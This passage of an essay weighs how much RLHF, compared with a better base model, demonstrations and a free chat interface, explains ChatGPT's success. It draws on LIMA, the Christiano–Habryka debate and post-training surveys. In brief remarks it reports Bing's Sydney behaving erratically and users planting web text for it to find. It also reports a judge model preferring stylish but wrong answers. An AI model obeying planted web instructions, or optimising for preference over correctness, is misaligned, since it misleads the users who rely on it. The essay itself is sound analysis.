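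The change of base model is a stronger rival to RLHF. Code-davinci-002, on which the later models were built, had learned from billions of lines of source code as well as ordinary text. Since text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 both used FeedME, comparing them gives a rough idea of what the new base contributed. On CoNLL 2003, a test of finding the names of people, places and organisations in a text, the scores without examples were:

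- text-davinci-001, on the old base: 18.9
- text-davinci-002, on the new base: 54.7
- text-davinci-003, after PPO: 50.5
- code-davinci-002, with no instruction training: 69.0

The score rose 36 points with the new base model and fell 4 points with PPO. This is an extreme case, and on SQuAD with three examples, text-davinci-001 did slightly better than text-davinci-002. Still, Ye's team found text-davinci-001 weaker than the later models on most tasks.

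Crediting the code itself would be premature, because OpenAI's documentation does not specify how the training of the two series differed. The new base model may also have been trained on newer or better text, and the datasets for FeedME may have changed. The comparison does show that much of the improvement between GPT-3 and ChatGPT happened before OpenAI applied PPO to the models it was selling.

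A base model, however capable, was also hard to use without careful prompting. When Ye and colleagues removed the word "Answer" from the end of their prompts, the original GPT-3 mostly stopped producing usable answers on most of the datasets they tried. A product in which people just ask for things therefore needed some kind of instruction training, but this doesn't settle whether that training had to be RLHF.

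### Better demonstrations

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) makes the best-known argument that imitation could have been enough. The researchers fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA on just 1,000 prompts with answers, using no reward model or reinforcement learning. They took 750 of the examples from online forums and wikiHow and wrote or edited the rest, aiming for varied prompts and a consistent style of answer.

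Crowdworkers then compared LIMA with other models on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's response as equal to or better than text-davinci-003's in 65% of cases and GPT-4's in 43%. LIMA also did better than a version of the same LLaMA model trained on 52,000 lower-quality examples.

Zhou and colleagues take this as support for their superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities in its original training, and that later training teaches it which format and style to use with people. The hypothesis resembles the view of RLHF as reweighting, but it also covers SFT and adds that very little data is needed.

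The experiment does not isolate the effect of RLHF, because LIMA and text-davinci-003 started from different base models. LLaMA was newer than GPT-3, and a better base could make up for less effective fine-tuning. The researchers also wrote 230 of the test prompts, and they acknowledge that their writers had been in contact with the writers of the training prompts.

LIMA is more useful for judging the SFT model in OpenAI's experiment. The answers Zhou's team wrote averaged 334 tokens, several times the length of InstructGPT's demonstrations. LIMA suggests that an SFT model trained on longer and better answers could have done much better against InstructGPT, though part of the gain might have come from length alone.

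Preference ratings don't show whether LIMA's answers were correct. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) describes a test in which researchers fine-tuned one copy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on the LIMA data and another on 1,000 school maths problems. On new maths problems, the LIMA version gave many wrong answers, yet GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred its responses. Evidently a model needs little training to learn a style that people like, and it can score well on preference without having the skill being tested. This weakens LIMA's claim to match other models, but the same doubt applies to any comparison based on preference, including those that favour RLHF.

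LIMA was also less dependable with sensitive requests. It responded safely to 80% of 30 such prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 that had malicious intent. Its training data included only 13 examples of this kind, so more might have helped. Such failures are a serious problem for a product open to the public.

### RLHF or a free chat window?

ChatGPT grew far faster than GPT-3 had. *GPT-3.5 + ChatGPT*, a page on a commentator's website, reports that GPT-3 took two years to reach a million subscribed users, while ChatGPT had a million users in five days and 100 million within two months. The 100 million figure seems to be an analyst's estimate.

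ChatGPT's training resembled InstructGPT's, with conversations added. According to OpenAI, trainers wrote dialogues with help from a model's suggestions, and the company mixed these with the InstructGPT data, which it had converted into dialogue form. Trainers also ranked alternative replies from their own conversations with the chatbot. OpenAI used these rankings to train reward models, then ran several rounds of PPO against them.

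Text-davinci-003 was also trained with PPO, and it came out two days before ChatGPT without causing comparable excitement. RLHF was therefore not sufficient for mass use. Two days is too short for a fair trial, but even with more time, a paid product for developers could hardly have reached 100 million people. We can't tell whether RLHF was necessary, because OpenAI never released a free chatbot trained only by imitation.

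In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano says he thinks the result would have been very similar without RLHF. He writes that imitation works nearly as well, and that RLHF was not yet very important to companies' profits. He describes the difference between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 as real but modest. He attributes ChatGPT's success more to training it for conversation with ordinary users and making it easy to try. People had not noticed how good language models had become since 2020, or even how good GPT-3 was, until ChatGPT made it apparent all at once.

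Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He attributed most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF, calling it the only substantial difference from GPT-3, and estimated that ChatGPT would bring about $10 billion of extra investment into AI. RLHF was not the only substantial difference, since the base model and the format had also changed. He and Christiano disagreed less about the money than it first seemed. Habryka was counting all AI investment in 2023, which he put at $200–500 billion, and Christiano accepted that ChatGPT might have raised a total that large by 2–5%. They still disagreed about how much of that increase was due to RLHF.

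Earlier chatbots had embarrassed their makers by saying offensive things. Habryka's better argument is that demonstrations that reliably prevent this would be much harder to write than ratings are to collect. According to a reply in the same discussion, the earlier chatbots failed mainly because their underlying models were far weaker than GPT-3.5.

A possible test came in early 2023, when Microsoft released its Bing chatbot, known as Sydney. It behaved so erratically that Habryka called it "economically unviable". He relied on a guess by the writer Gwern that Microsoft had trained Sydney on chat transcripts without RLHF. If Gwern was right, Sydney was the missing example of a public chatbot trained only by imitation.

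The guess about Sydney's training may be wrong, and even if it is right, Microsoft may have done the training badly. One commenter pointed out that Sydney often repeated itself, while text-davinci-002 and Google's early LaMDA model did not, even though neither had RLHF. Sydney could also search the web, and some users planted text online for it to find. ChatGPT did not face that kind of attack at launch.

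Another commenter had run several small Turing tests on text-davinci-002 with poor results, and found ChatGPT clearly better at dialogue on the day it came out. Someone else thought ChatGPT was about as good as text-davinci-003 but more annoying, with a worse interface. These are anecdotes, but they fit the idea that most of the gain was already present in text-davinci-003.

Both main participants had reasons to favor the positions they took. Christiano was defending his work against Habryka's charge that it had sped up dangerous technology, a defense that is easier to make if RLHF had little commercial effect. Christiano had also left OpenAI at the start of 2021, well before ChatGPT, so his account of its development was not first-hand.

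Perhaps the most useful suggestion in the discussion is that RLHF improves good responses only modestly but does more to prevent bad ones, though the commenter who made it called it a fairly uninformed guess. If it is right, average scores on standard tests would understate RLHF's commercial value, because one bad response can hurt a public chatbot more than many slightly better ones can help it. It would also explain why companies chose RLHF even though imitation came close on ordinary requests. But the tests by Ye and colleagues and Scale did not look for rare failures, and OpenAI has not published a comparison of ChatGPT with and without RLHF.

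### RLHF's share of training today

RLHF is now one part of a longer training process, and its share is hard to quantify. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) describes the three InstructGPT steps as the standard recipe of 2022 and 2023. By 2024, openly published recipes had replaced the separate reward model with direct preference optimisation and added reinforcement learning on answers that a program can verify. Companies that kept their methods private were still using many stages of RLHF. In 2025, DeepSeek's R1 model made large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning the centre of the process, and in 2026 some developers began training many specialist models and using them as teachers for another model.
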